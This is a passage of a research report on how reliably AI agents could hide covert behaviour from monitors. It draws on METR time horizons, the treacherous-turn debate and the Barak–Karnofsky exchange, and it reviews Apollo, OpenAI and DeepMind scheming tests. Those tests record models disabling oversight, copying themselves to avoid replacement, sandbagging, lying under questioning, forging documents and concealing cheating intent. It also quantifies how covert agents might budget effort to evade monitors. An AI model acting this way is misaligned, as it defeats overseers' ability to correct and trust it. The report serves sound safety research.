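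METR does not try to measure the 99% horizon directly, although doing so would settle some of this. An agent would have to pass about 300 varied tasks of similar length without a single failure before anyone could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to do them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

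Human time is also a poor guide to risk on the short tasks a cautious agent would have to stick to. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On that curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The 99% horizons of 17 and 20 minutes both lie in this flat stretch, and the one-minute estimate lies just below it.

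### Errors that lead to more errors

Comparing tasks of different lengths cannot show what happens within a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues studied this more directly by giving models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy at each step still fell over long runs, and earlier errors made later ones more likely.

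That is the opposite of a falling hazard, but both findings can be true. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which reviews such experiments, notes that errors led to more errors in models that answered without reasoning first. The Chinese model Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn. Also, an agent that makes a mistake on one of METR's tasks and repairs it still passes. And a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a rising risk within each run.

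When errors cluster, more runs are error-free than the average error rate suggests. The software agents from the previous section got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous step, they get about 4.8% of steps wrong overall. Of their 50-step runs, 22% would then be free of errors, compared with 9% if errors occurred independently at the same overall rate.

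If slips cluster in the same way, fewer runs contain any slips, but those that do contain more of them. This helps a developer whose monitors are weak, because a run with many slips gives them several chances to catch one. A developer who already catches nearly every slip does worse, because extra slips in the same run barely raise the chance of detection, while more runs have no slips and go undetected.

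Asking an agent to check its work doesn't reliably stop errors from accumulating. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that prompting models to reconsider can make them change correct answers to wrong ones, and recommends that evaluations count these new errors as well as the ones corrected.

### How long the horizons are now

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes later that year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*).

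Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a similar doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. If k is 0.6 and stays there, a horizon that doubles every 129 days means the hazard halves about every 215 days, or seven months. Agents' errors would then be getting rarer more slowly than their horizons are growing.

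Since the summer of 2026 the measurements have become harder to use. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it threw those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Naam cites an estimate, inferred from a capability index, that the strongest models available can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

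Horizons also depend on whether the model may write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that this OpenAI model's 50% horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, using mathematics alone. The researchers had earlier predicted about 7 minutes by 2028. The no-CoT horizon matters for monitors that read an agent's notes, because they can't see reasoning that the agent doesn't write down.

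### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the differences that METR lists: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. METR (2026) adds that none requires an extended exchange with a human. Companies have begun to measure the gap between benchmark and workplace, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance.

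OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged by kind of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas METR found four hours for Mythos Preview. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

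OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the shape of the curve, since tasks in the longer band take about twice as long. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to 21%, but it fell only to 35%. The success rate in the March figures also fell less than predicted, to 13% rather than 5%. Both pairs fit a Weibull curve with k between 0.4 and 0.5, which is lower than Hamilton's values for AI agents.

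By the same calculation, the hazard roughly halved in seven months, with little change in k. That matches the pace implied by METR's doubling time, though Naam, who looked at 80% success between June and October, found much slower growth than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, and OpenAI's tasks surely vary in difficulty as much as METR's do. Still, the falling hazard and nearly constant k seem to hold outside the benchmark where signs of them first appeared.

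### From failed tasks to slips

All of this evidence is about failures on assigned tasks. Nobody has shown that slips in concealment follow the same curve, and there are reasons to expect they don't.

A time horizon ignores errors that the agent repairs. If an agent makes ten mistakes during a task, fixes them all and passes, METR records a success. If those ten mistakes had been slips in a covert plan, and the watchers had a 5% chance of catching each one, they would have caught the agent 40% of the time. METR's tasks are also forgiving, whereas a covert agent may not get a second chance after somebody sees a mistake. For both reasons, an agent may be much worse at staying hidden than at finishing its work.

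Other failures, such as those GPT-5 repeats on every attempt because it lacks some skill, might well go unnoticed in a covert plan. Counting them as slips would overstate how good the watchers are at catching agents.

Concealment also depends on other people, which METR's tasks leave out. A scoring program applies the same test whatever the agent did earlier, but a reviewer can become suspicious, ask a question or go back through the logs. An agent ten hours into a job has often got past the hard part, so it may be less likely to fail. If the job is covert, however, the agent has also left ten hours of records that someone might still read, so its risk of exposure could be rising.

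## Is deception harder to do reliably than honest work?

If agents are worse at hiding than at working, the watchers' advantage will last longer than the time horizons suggest. People argued about whether to expect such a gap well before anyone could measure it, and at first they were arguing about AIs far more capable than any that existed at the time.

### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

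The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the pessimistic view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI whose values differ slightly from ours. While it is weak, the difference hardly matters, because it can do only simple things that people want anyway. Later it becomes clever enough to see that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values, so it behaves well. Once nobody can stop it, it starts acting on those values, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

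The treacherous turn undermines an obvious safety test of watching an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021) quotes Bostrom's explanation that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave well while confined.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build human-level AI, reviewed Bostrom's book at length in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He conceded that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He also suggested experimenting on weaker AIs to find the conditions that produce one, which is roughly what researchers now do.

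His main argument, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was that a system with limited resources can learn to have human values much more easily than it can learn to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He compared this to people who live in a foreign culture for a long time and usually end up adopting it sincerely.

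The argument requires that people teach the AI their values consistently while its intelligence grows to the human level, and that the AI have little computing power beyond what its teachers' requests need. The second condition fits current practice poorly, since developers now routinely let agents think for longer about harder jobs. Goertzel also allowed that the argument might hold for some designs and not others. In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he calls the thesis far from definitively proven.

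Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's scenario the "sordid stumble". In this scenario, an AI with the wrong values reveals them before it can deceive anyone about them. On this view, it will probably do something people dislike before it has learned that they dislike it and before it knows how to pretend to have different values.

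They then tried to estimate how much the disagreement matters. Their model multiplies six probabilities to get the chance that a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe. One of the six is the chance that people fail to contain the AI, which they put at 0.6 if Bostrom is right about deception and 0.5 if Goertzel is. They gave Goertzel's view a weight of 0.9, so the combined figure was 0.51. With their other estimates, the chance of catastrophe came to about 25%. Giving Bostrom's view full weight instead raises it only to 30%.

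The effect is small because they assumed it would be. They let the dispute change the probability of containment by only a tenth, since containment also depends on things like how fast the AI improves. They had little confidence in any of the figures and offered them mainly as an illustration. They also remarked that an AI that is bad at deceiving people can still succeed if nobody is trying hard to notice, and a skilled one can fail if people are. That remark has held up better than the figures. In this report's terms, the slip rate e is only one of the two factors in e × q.

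Their reason for favouring Goertzel is out of date. They observed that AIs in 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near outwitting people with a web of lies. *AI Deception* (2023) describes GPT-4 pretending to have a vision disability to get a real person to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it, and Pluribus, a poker program from Meta, bluffing human players into folding. But neither needed a web of lies, because a bluff lasts for one hand and GPT-4's story had to hold up for only one short conversation.

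### When lying is hard and when it is easy

A simple calculation illustrates Goertzel's remark about webs. Suppose an agent makes false statements that must all be consistent with one another. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of containing a contradiction that somebody notices, the agent avoids detection 96% of the time with ten statements and less than 1% of the time with a hundred.

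The risk grows with each lie, rather than staying constant per step as in (1 − h)^n, because a new lie can contradict any of the earlier ones. The hundredth lie has 99 earlier lies to contradict and the second has only one, so the hundredth carries about 99 times the risk. An honest agent's statements agree with each other because they describe the same world, and if it forgets something it can look again.

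The calculation assumes that someone compares the statements. If a hundred people each hear one lie, and never talk to one another or read the records, nobody will notice when the lies contradict each other. It also assumes that the agent keeps telling new lies. An agent that leaves one fact out of a report, or tells a single lie that nothing else depends on, doesn't have a growing set of lies to keep consistent.

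In such cases, deception may well be easier than the work it replaces. Tests will fail if a program doesn't run, but a false claim that it runs only has to convince a reader. Gemini's sabotaged training job had to look normal and remove nothing, which was presumably easier than removing the right concepts without damaging the model. One of OpenAI's coding agents needed no skill to falsely deny that it had removed a monitor.

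Whether deception is harder to do reliably than honest work depends on how long the deception must last and how many facts it involves. An agent that has to keep its operators' trust by doing its job, while also hiding something, can't succeed at both more often than it succeeds at the harder of the two. If it manages each 80% of the time, independently, it manages both 64% of the time. But if it needs to deceive only once, about something nobody checks, its record at honest work is little help in predicting whether it will succeed.

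### Misleading people without a clumsy first lie

The sordid stumble depends on an early stage when the AI has started to lie but does it badly. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author argue that this stage might never happen. They imagine a company that wants to show people only unbiased news. Readers label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company trains an AI to choose stories that will get the "unbiased" label.

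The AI is then learning to make stories seem unbiased to readers who are themselves biased. At first it finds by trial and error that certain stories please certain readers. Next it might discover that putting one obviously slanted story among twenty others makes the others look fair. If the company rewards it for results over a month rather than a day, it can gain by shifting what readers believe so that they label its stories unbiased more often. It then works out which approach suits each type of reader, until it has one for everyone.

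The AI misleads people as a by-product of the task the company trained it for, without ever deciding to lie, so it gets better at misleading as it gets better at its job. It may even appear less capable than it is. For example, if readers get angry when they learn that a machine wrote their news, the AI may learn to write stories that sound more mechanical.

Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an AI told to please its sponsor does so honestly for years by being useful, until it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead. Before then it has nothing to hide, so it tells no clumsy lies that someone could catch.

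These examples remove one warning sign, but others remain. The newsfeed's influence would be visible in what it chose for billions of readers, and nothing in the story suggests that it hides those choices from the company. A commenter on the essay added that developers could put such an AI in a test world with simulated people and see whether it manipulated them. The AI would then have to either manipulate them openly or deliberately hold back, as in the treacherous turn.

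Muehlhauser found a real case of misleading behaviour that involved no intelligence. Around 2001 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he measured the new organism in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they were in the test environment.

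Ofria made the test look like the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms then sped up only some of the time, so some still passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed down each family line and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Every organism that copied too fast during the test gave itself away, a sordid stumble, and the system deleted it. These deletions bred organisms that didn't stumble. Armstrong and his co-author similarly warn that it would be disastrous to restart and adjust an AI after every alarm until the alarm stopped sounding. OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised models for writing down their intention to cheat. The models kept cheating but hid the intention.

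Ofria caught the organisms because he could see that they were multiplying too fast outside the test, however they behaved in it.

*Treacherous Turn*, a short reference entry on the debate, says the answer depends partly on how common deception is and how complex human values are. It adds that an AI is less likely to stumble if many tasks reward it for being more capable in general while few reward it for having exactly our goals. That describes how developers train agents today fairly well. Agents learn to write code, search and persuade from a very wide range of tasks, and they learn the skills they would need for deception in the process.

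### Can an unreliable system deceive reliably?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made the version of the argument closest to this report's subject in a 2023 online exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Barak observed that GPT-4 could do amazing things but sometimes failed to multiply two fairly small numbers. He argued that if developers can't make an AI perfect at the task they trained it for, there is no reason to expect it to be anywhere near perfect at deception.

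Karnofsky agreed about the AIs of the time but expected them to become more reliable, partly because customers would pay for reliability. He called this a double-edged sword, since an AI that rarely makes mistakes at work may also rarely make them when deceiving people.

Barak's reply was about cost. In much of computing, reliability is cheap. Take a program that gives the right answer two thirds of the time, with independent errors. Run it repeatedly and go with the majority:

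| Runs | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 11 | 12% |
| 51 | 0.7% |
| 101 | 0.03% |

The error falls exponentially with the number of runs, so each tenfold cut in error takes about the same number of extra runs. Engineers can use this to build very reliable systems out of unreliable parts.

According to Barak, however, when developers make a neural network bigger and use k times as much computation, its error falls only in proportion to k^(−α), where α is a constant below one. If α is 0.5, a tenfold cut in errors takes 100 times the computation, and going from 95% to 99.9% reliability takes 2,500 times. If α is 0.25, even the tenfold cut takes 10,000 times. He therefore expected AIs to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive than what GPT-4 could do before they reached 99.9% reliability on GPT-4's own tasks.

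He added that the extra effort might give the agent away. An agent that wanted a 99.9% chance of not getting caught would have to use a very noticeable amount of computation, and would do its assigned job less efficiently than an honest agent.

How strong this argument is depends on how safe the agent wants to be. Suppose it needs 50 covert steps and starts with a 1% risk of exposure at each, and that more computation reduces this risk with α at 0.5:

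| Chance of staying hidden for 50 steps | Exposure rate needed per step | Computation needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1% | the starting amount |
| 90% | 0.21% | 23 times as much |
| 99% | 0.02% | 2,500 times as much |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | 250,000 times as much |

As Barak said, an agent that insists on 99.9% reliability needs an absurd amount of extra resources, but one that accepts 61% needs none. His argument is therefore reassuring mainly about agents with a lot to lose.

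Karnofsky doubted that avoiding detection takes a huge amount of extra computation, and said he would feel much calmer if it did. He pointed out that people are also fairly unreliable, but they take more care when it matters, check each other's work and follow procedures. An AI could likewise learn to judge which of its own thoughts are uncertain and important, and focus its effort on those.

If only 10 of an agent's 1,000 steps are covert, and it spends 100 times the usual effort on those ten, its total effort roughly doubles. Spending that much on every step would increase the total a hundredfold. Anyone who looked at the effort spent on each step would still notice the difference, because the ten covert steps would account for about half the total.

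Karnofsky also argued that people manage to go undercover, carry out coups and work every day beside colleagues they would fire if they could. They do this by following simple rules, such as being nice except in the rare situation where hostility would help them. They don't need to be perfect, because much of what people do is ambiguous, and he thought observers might attribute an AI's odd behaviour to bugs.

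### What reasoning models have shown

Since that exchange, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, which allow a partial test of both positions. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of the first one, o1, gave results on a mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and went with the most common answer, it solved 83%. When it answered 1,000 times and a trained scoring system picked the best, it solved 93%.

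Taking the majority of 64 answers only cut o1's error rate from 26% to 17%. If its errors had been independent, the majority would almost never have been wrong. Fitting Barak's formula to those two error rates gives an α of about 0.1, and the version with 1,000 answers gives about 0.2, both well below the 0.5 in the tables above. Voting helped so little because a model tends to get the same problems wrong each time, which also made many copies less useful to the watchers. If it is wrong more often than right on a problem, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong.

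So Barak was right that running a model more times would not be an easy way to make it highly reliable. His forecast about impressive feats has also held up. Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, but it still got dates wrong.

The big gain in the o1 results came from training a model to reason, which neither voting nor size alone would have achieved. Barak's formula describes the effect of scaling up one method, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a new one. He also called progress on reliability very slow, but whether it is depends on how much time the people monitoring the agents need. METR's horizons have doubled about every 130 days since 2023. At that pace, a tenfold cut in the risk of failure at ordinary work takes about 14 months if the hazard is constant during a task, or about two years if the hazard falls as the task goes on,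 with k at 0.6.

Karnofsky and Barak both correctly expected agents to learn to vary their effort. Barak pointed out that in 2023 ChatGPT spent the same computation on a joke as on medical advice. An agent's effort now varies a great deal between honest steps, so a burst of extra thought is weaker evidence that something is wrong than it would have been in 2023.

But for now, models do most of this extra thinking in writing. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that they can manage only much shorter tasks without written reasoning. An agent that needs to think hard about staying hidden therefore has to do much of that thinking where a monitor can read it, provided that the written reasoning is honest and someone saves it. This supports Barak's suggestion that effort is visible, though the monitor sees the content of the reasoning rather than the amount of computation used.

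Agents become reliable most easily on tasks where they can check whether they have succeeded. Software can check each line of a mathematical proof, for example, so even an agent that errs often can keep trying until every line is right. A covert agent has no comparable way to check whether a reviewer believed it. It can't tell a reviewer who noticed nothing from one who noticed and kept quiet, so it may be unable to learn from its mistakes or even discover them. Developers could accidentally provide this feedback in training if they reward models for satisfying a reviewer or a monitor. Otherwise, I expect agents to become reliable at hiding later than they become reliable at honest work.

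### Would failures grow in plain sight?

Barak, who by then also worked at OpenAI, restated his case in 2025 in reply to an analogy about a colleague called Bob. In the analogy, you test Bob by making him the pretend dictator of your town, he behaves well, and you then make him the real dictator of the country. Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns with tasks lasting minutes, then becoming junior workers, then managers of other Bobs, and perhaps eventually mayors. He argued that bad intentions could come as a surprise at the end only if every generation had hidden them perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else.

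He did not think this was impossible, and he accepted that powerful AIs could cause a catastrophe. But he thought people would probably see increasingly large failures first. If it ended badly, he thought, people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

If developers have an independent 50% chance of catching each generation's hidden intentions, five generations in a row will all go undetected only 3% of the time. Even if the chance of catching each one is 20%, all five will go undetected only about a third of the time. The chances may not be independent, however. If each generation is trained partly on its predecessor's output, or if developers test them all in the same way, whatever fooled people about the first may fool them about the rest.

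One of several people who replied wanted developers to get existing failures, including improper refusals, deleted codebases and lies in written reasoning, close to zero before going further. The commenter said that the methods so far don't work in the easy cases, but people are asking others to trust that they will work in the hard ones.

Another commenter described a loop that they think the industry is already in. A company sees a problem but invests too little in fixing it until it gets in the way of the product. By then the company can't wait for a proper solution, so it uses one that makes the problem rarer without removing it. The model becomes usable, the remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect, and the company builds a more capable model and starts again. Ofria's organisms went through a small version of this loop. If the commenter is right, falling rates of bad behaviour look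 like progress even when they partly reflect worse detection, much as the number of catches did in the second section's arithmetic.

A further reply accepted that people might catch and fix many failures, but argued that they could still lose. Developers can improve their monitoring after each failure they see, but they can't easily test it on an AI that really could take over, because such a situation is hard to fake convincingly. If the monitoring fails in the real situation, they won't get a chance to fix it. Until then, an AI that had briefly considered takeover and dropped the idea because it couldn't win would look the same as one that had never considered it.

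This last objection is the hardest to answer, but it applies only to an agent that waits for a decisive moment. With the smaller harms that agents could do now, developers can try again after a failure. The incidents of 2026 also support Barak's prediction that failures would be visible, since they were public and some were more serious than any from the year before.

### How long people stay hidden

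Karnofsky's examples of people who deceive successfully deserve checking, since there are records of how long some of them lasted.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases of employees defrauding their employers. The typical fraud had gone on for 12 months before anyone discovered it. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, about three times as many as internal audits did. 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means.

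A fraudster who submits two false invoices a week will have submitted 104 after 12 months. If the odds of discovery by then are even, each invoice carries a risk of about 0.7%. An AI agent could match this without being especially careful. The software agents described earlier got nearly 5% of their steps wrong. If every one of those errors could expose the agent, but watchers caught only one in seven, it would last for as many covert acts as the fraudster.

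Network intruders don't last nearly as long. The security firm Mandiant reported in 2025 that the intruders it investigated in 2024 typically went unnoticed for 11 days, compared with 416 days in 2011. Part of this drop doesn't reflect better detection, because many intruders now reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. Even so, the affected firms first learned of 57% of the intrusions from someone outside. These figures give little support to the intruder's dilemma in practice, though the trend favours defenders.

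The time before detection varies most among spies. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Aldrich Ames of the CIA lasted nine years, and Ana Montes, who worked for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, lasted about sixteen. By contrast, when Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, tried to sell submarine secrets in 2020, the foreign government he wrote to handed his letter to the FBI.

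The long-lasting spies made mistakes. Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary. Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, reported his suspicions in 1990, and the bureau did not follow up. They lasted because q was low, even among people whose job was catching spies. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a deceiver doesn't have to be perfect, but it is weaker evidence that people are good at deception, since a more attentive employer could have caught both men years earlier.

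Agents can also act much faster than people. Eleven days is a short stay for a human intruder, but an agent can take thousands of steps in that time. If an agent performed the fraudster's 104 acts in an afternoon, a monthly review of the accounts would come too late, even if each act carried the same risk of detection.

All of these figures leave out people who were never caught, which biases them towards short careers. Suppose that a third of all frauds never come to light and that, among the rest, half of those still hidden are discovered every 12 months. It would then take 24 months for half of all frauds to surface. If half of all frauds never came to light, the share discovered would never quite reach half. Nobody knows what share of frauds or spies is never discovered.

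Grimes's model of leaking conspiracies has the same gap. It is also a poor guide to AI agents because it assumes that everyone who knows the secret is equally likely to reveal it, independently of the others, whereas real organisers choose people they trust. A single agent needs no accomplices, so it avoids the main risk in the model. If many copies of an agent take part, their decisions about whether to reveal the secret are unlikely to be independent, and each copy may be about as likely to reveal it as the next.

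That likeness gives developers an advantage that spy-catchers lack. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that catching one spy may leave the others undiscovered, whereas catching a scheming model once might help enormously, because developers can then run experiments on its behaviour. When the FBI arrested Hanssen, it learned nothing about whether his colleagues were loyal, but a developer who catches one copy of a model can put thousands of others in the same situation and see what they do.

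## What did the clumsy scheming in tests of 2024 and 2025 show?

AI scheming has a reputation for clumsiness mostly because of tests that researchers ran in 2024 and 2025. The models wrote down their plans, forgot steps and often confessed when asked. Those models are now several generations old, and their successors do well at some things they did badly. The tests still matter because they are among the best-documented cases of models hiding things badly, and how long people can keep catching covert models depends on why these attempts failed.

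### Apollo's tests of December 2024

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, published "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming" on December 5, 2024. Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model received a goal, some routine work, and a computer with files and tools. While working, it came across a message showing that the people in charge had a different goal, and often that they were monitoring the model or planned to replace it.

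In a talk also titled *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, the paper's lead author, Meinke (2025), said that a scheming model needs a goal, the knowledge that its developers would object and are watching, and the insight that it should therefore work against them in secret. A model that already has all of these is very hard to observe, so Apollo supplied the goal and the knowledge and tested only whether the model would conclude that it should act in secret.

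In many runs Apollo also added a nudge, telling the model to make sure it achieved its goal in the long term because "nothing else matters". *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*, a summary of the study, gives results with and without the nudge:

| Covert act | With the nudge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to switch off monitoring | Claude 3 Opus 5%, Llama 3.1 3%, o1 2% | Claude 3 Opus and o1 0.3% each, Llama 3.1 never |
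| Copies itself to another server | Claude 3 Opus 10%, the highest rate | Only Gemini 1.5 did anything to protect itself |
| Deletes its new instructions | Four of the six models, at least 1% each | Claude 3 Opus 0.3% |
| Invents the scores in a cost ranking | o1 22% | o1 5% |

Apollo ran the monitoring test about 300 times, so 5% is 15 runs and 0.3% is one. The rates were much higher in a test of whether models behave differently once they believe nobody is monitoring them. In roughly 40% of cases, Gemini 1.5, o1 and Llama 3.1 pursued the developers' goal during a supposed evaluation and their own goal afterwards.

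Apollo then questioned the models that had acted covertly. TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus confessed in over 80% of cases, but o1 in only about 20%. Meinke said o1 kept lying in over 85% of cases. A few pointed questions stopped the faulty release in the simulated laboratory case. Such questions would have worked on most of these models, but usually not on o1.

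The models gave themselves away mainly in their own writing. In one run, Claude 3 Opus reasoned that it could copy itself over the model that was due to replace it, and then copied a file it believed was itself. When questioned, it reasoned that it should be vague because an open admission might help people find another way to shut it down. It then answered that it wasn't sure how this could have happened. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a plausible denial, but the reasoning contained the whole plan. The model had also misjudged its situation, because the file it copied was not a model.

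Some covert behaviour left far fewer signs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of a simple maths test right when it had reason to do well, but 34% when a document said that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical abilities. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Sonnet could do it even when Apollo stopped it from writing out its reasoning, so the main evidence was the gap between the two scores. Meinke said that o1 sometimes changed data in ways a reader would not notice, or would not recognise as deliberate. Of the models tested, o1 kept up its deception best, and it was also the hardest for outsiders to read because OpenAI did not show users its actual reasoning.

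Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told TIME it was "not much comfort" that the reasoning revealed the deception, because real systems would produce too much reasoning for people to monitor. Using AI models as monitors partly addresses this problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that such results are fragile and often wrong by 50%, though usually not by 90%. If so, a measured rate of 5% might reflect a true rate of 2.5%, but the true rate is unlikely to be close to zero.

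In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025), Apollo Research repeated the tests on newer models and found higher rates of scheming on average, with wide variation between tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment with invented signatures, drafted a false press release and wrote a script meant to keep restoring its preferred settings. It made a mistake in the script's schedule, and Apollo thought the strategy would probably have failed even in the simplified test. The forged commitment was also conspicuous, since it included $5 billion in penalties. The version that Anthropic released schemed about half as often when Apollo left out the nudge.

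### Fewer covert acts, or better hidden ones?

By September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI were trying to train models out of such behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, though the category is much broader because it doesn't require a long-term goal.

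In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training", researchers taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that other researchers built independently of the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

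A few failures remained. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the models sometimes cited the rules correctly while breaking them, or misquoted them to justify a deception. Before training one model on the rules, the researchers also gave it a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The training mostly suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back.

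OpenAI warned that training may cause a fall like this either by removing the tendency to act covertly or by teaching the model to conceal it, and the two look the same from outside. It is hard to believe that concealment alone explains this fall. If the researchers had recognised 90% of o3's covert actions before training, and o3 acted covertly just as often afterwards, they would have recognised only about 3% after training. o3 would have had to become far better at hiding its actions while still writing out its reasoning. Concealment could still explain part of the fall, but the researchers could not tell how much, because their results depended on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

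Another difficulty is that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks such as "this might be a test". According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), removing the remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The training against scheming also increased the share of cases with such remarks, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

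These figures give a rough estimate of the remarks' effect. If a remark about testing nearly halves the chance of a covert action but appears in only one case in twenty, it lowers the overall rate by 2% or 3%. Training lowered the rate by 97%, so the suspicions that the models wrote down explain very little of the improvement. Unwritten suspicions could explain more, and editing the text can't remove them.

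The improvement may have been smaller in ordinary use. On conversations chosen to represent real ChatGPT traffic, training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but says one possible cause is models recognizing that they are being tested.

Models were already becoming more aware that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate of this awareness at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Apollo, which Marius Hobbhahn runs, had to repair its older tests after models noticed implausible dates and files too small to contain a model. In May 2026 Apollo found its highest rate of awareness so far, in Meta's Muse Spark. A low rate of covert action in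 a recent test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate would have been in 2024.

### Instructed to hide

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming* describes five stealth tests, in which a model was told to complete a main task and a forbidden side task without getting caught. To pass a test, the model had to outperform a typical person on it. The best models of May 2025 passed two of the five. They managed some tasks that took a single step or involved nudging a person's decision, but struggled when they had to plan several steps.

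In one test, the model worked as a personal assistant and had to make its user miss a meeting without leaving evidence, which took four steps. Models completed one step, sometimes a second, and almost never the remaining two, which included dealing with the record of what they had done. People always completed the first three steps and often remembered the fourth.

DeepMind also tested situational awareness, meaning whether a model understands its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. The most capable models passed two of the 11 tests, and six of the tests were never solved by any model. Often the model didn't notice a limit on what it could do. DeepMind concluded that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming even if they tried, and said it would have to revisit that conclusion as models improved.

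### Deception on longer jobs

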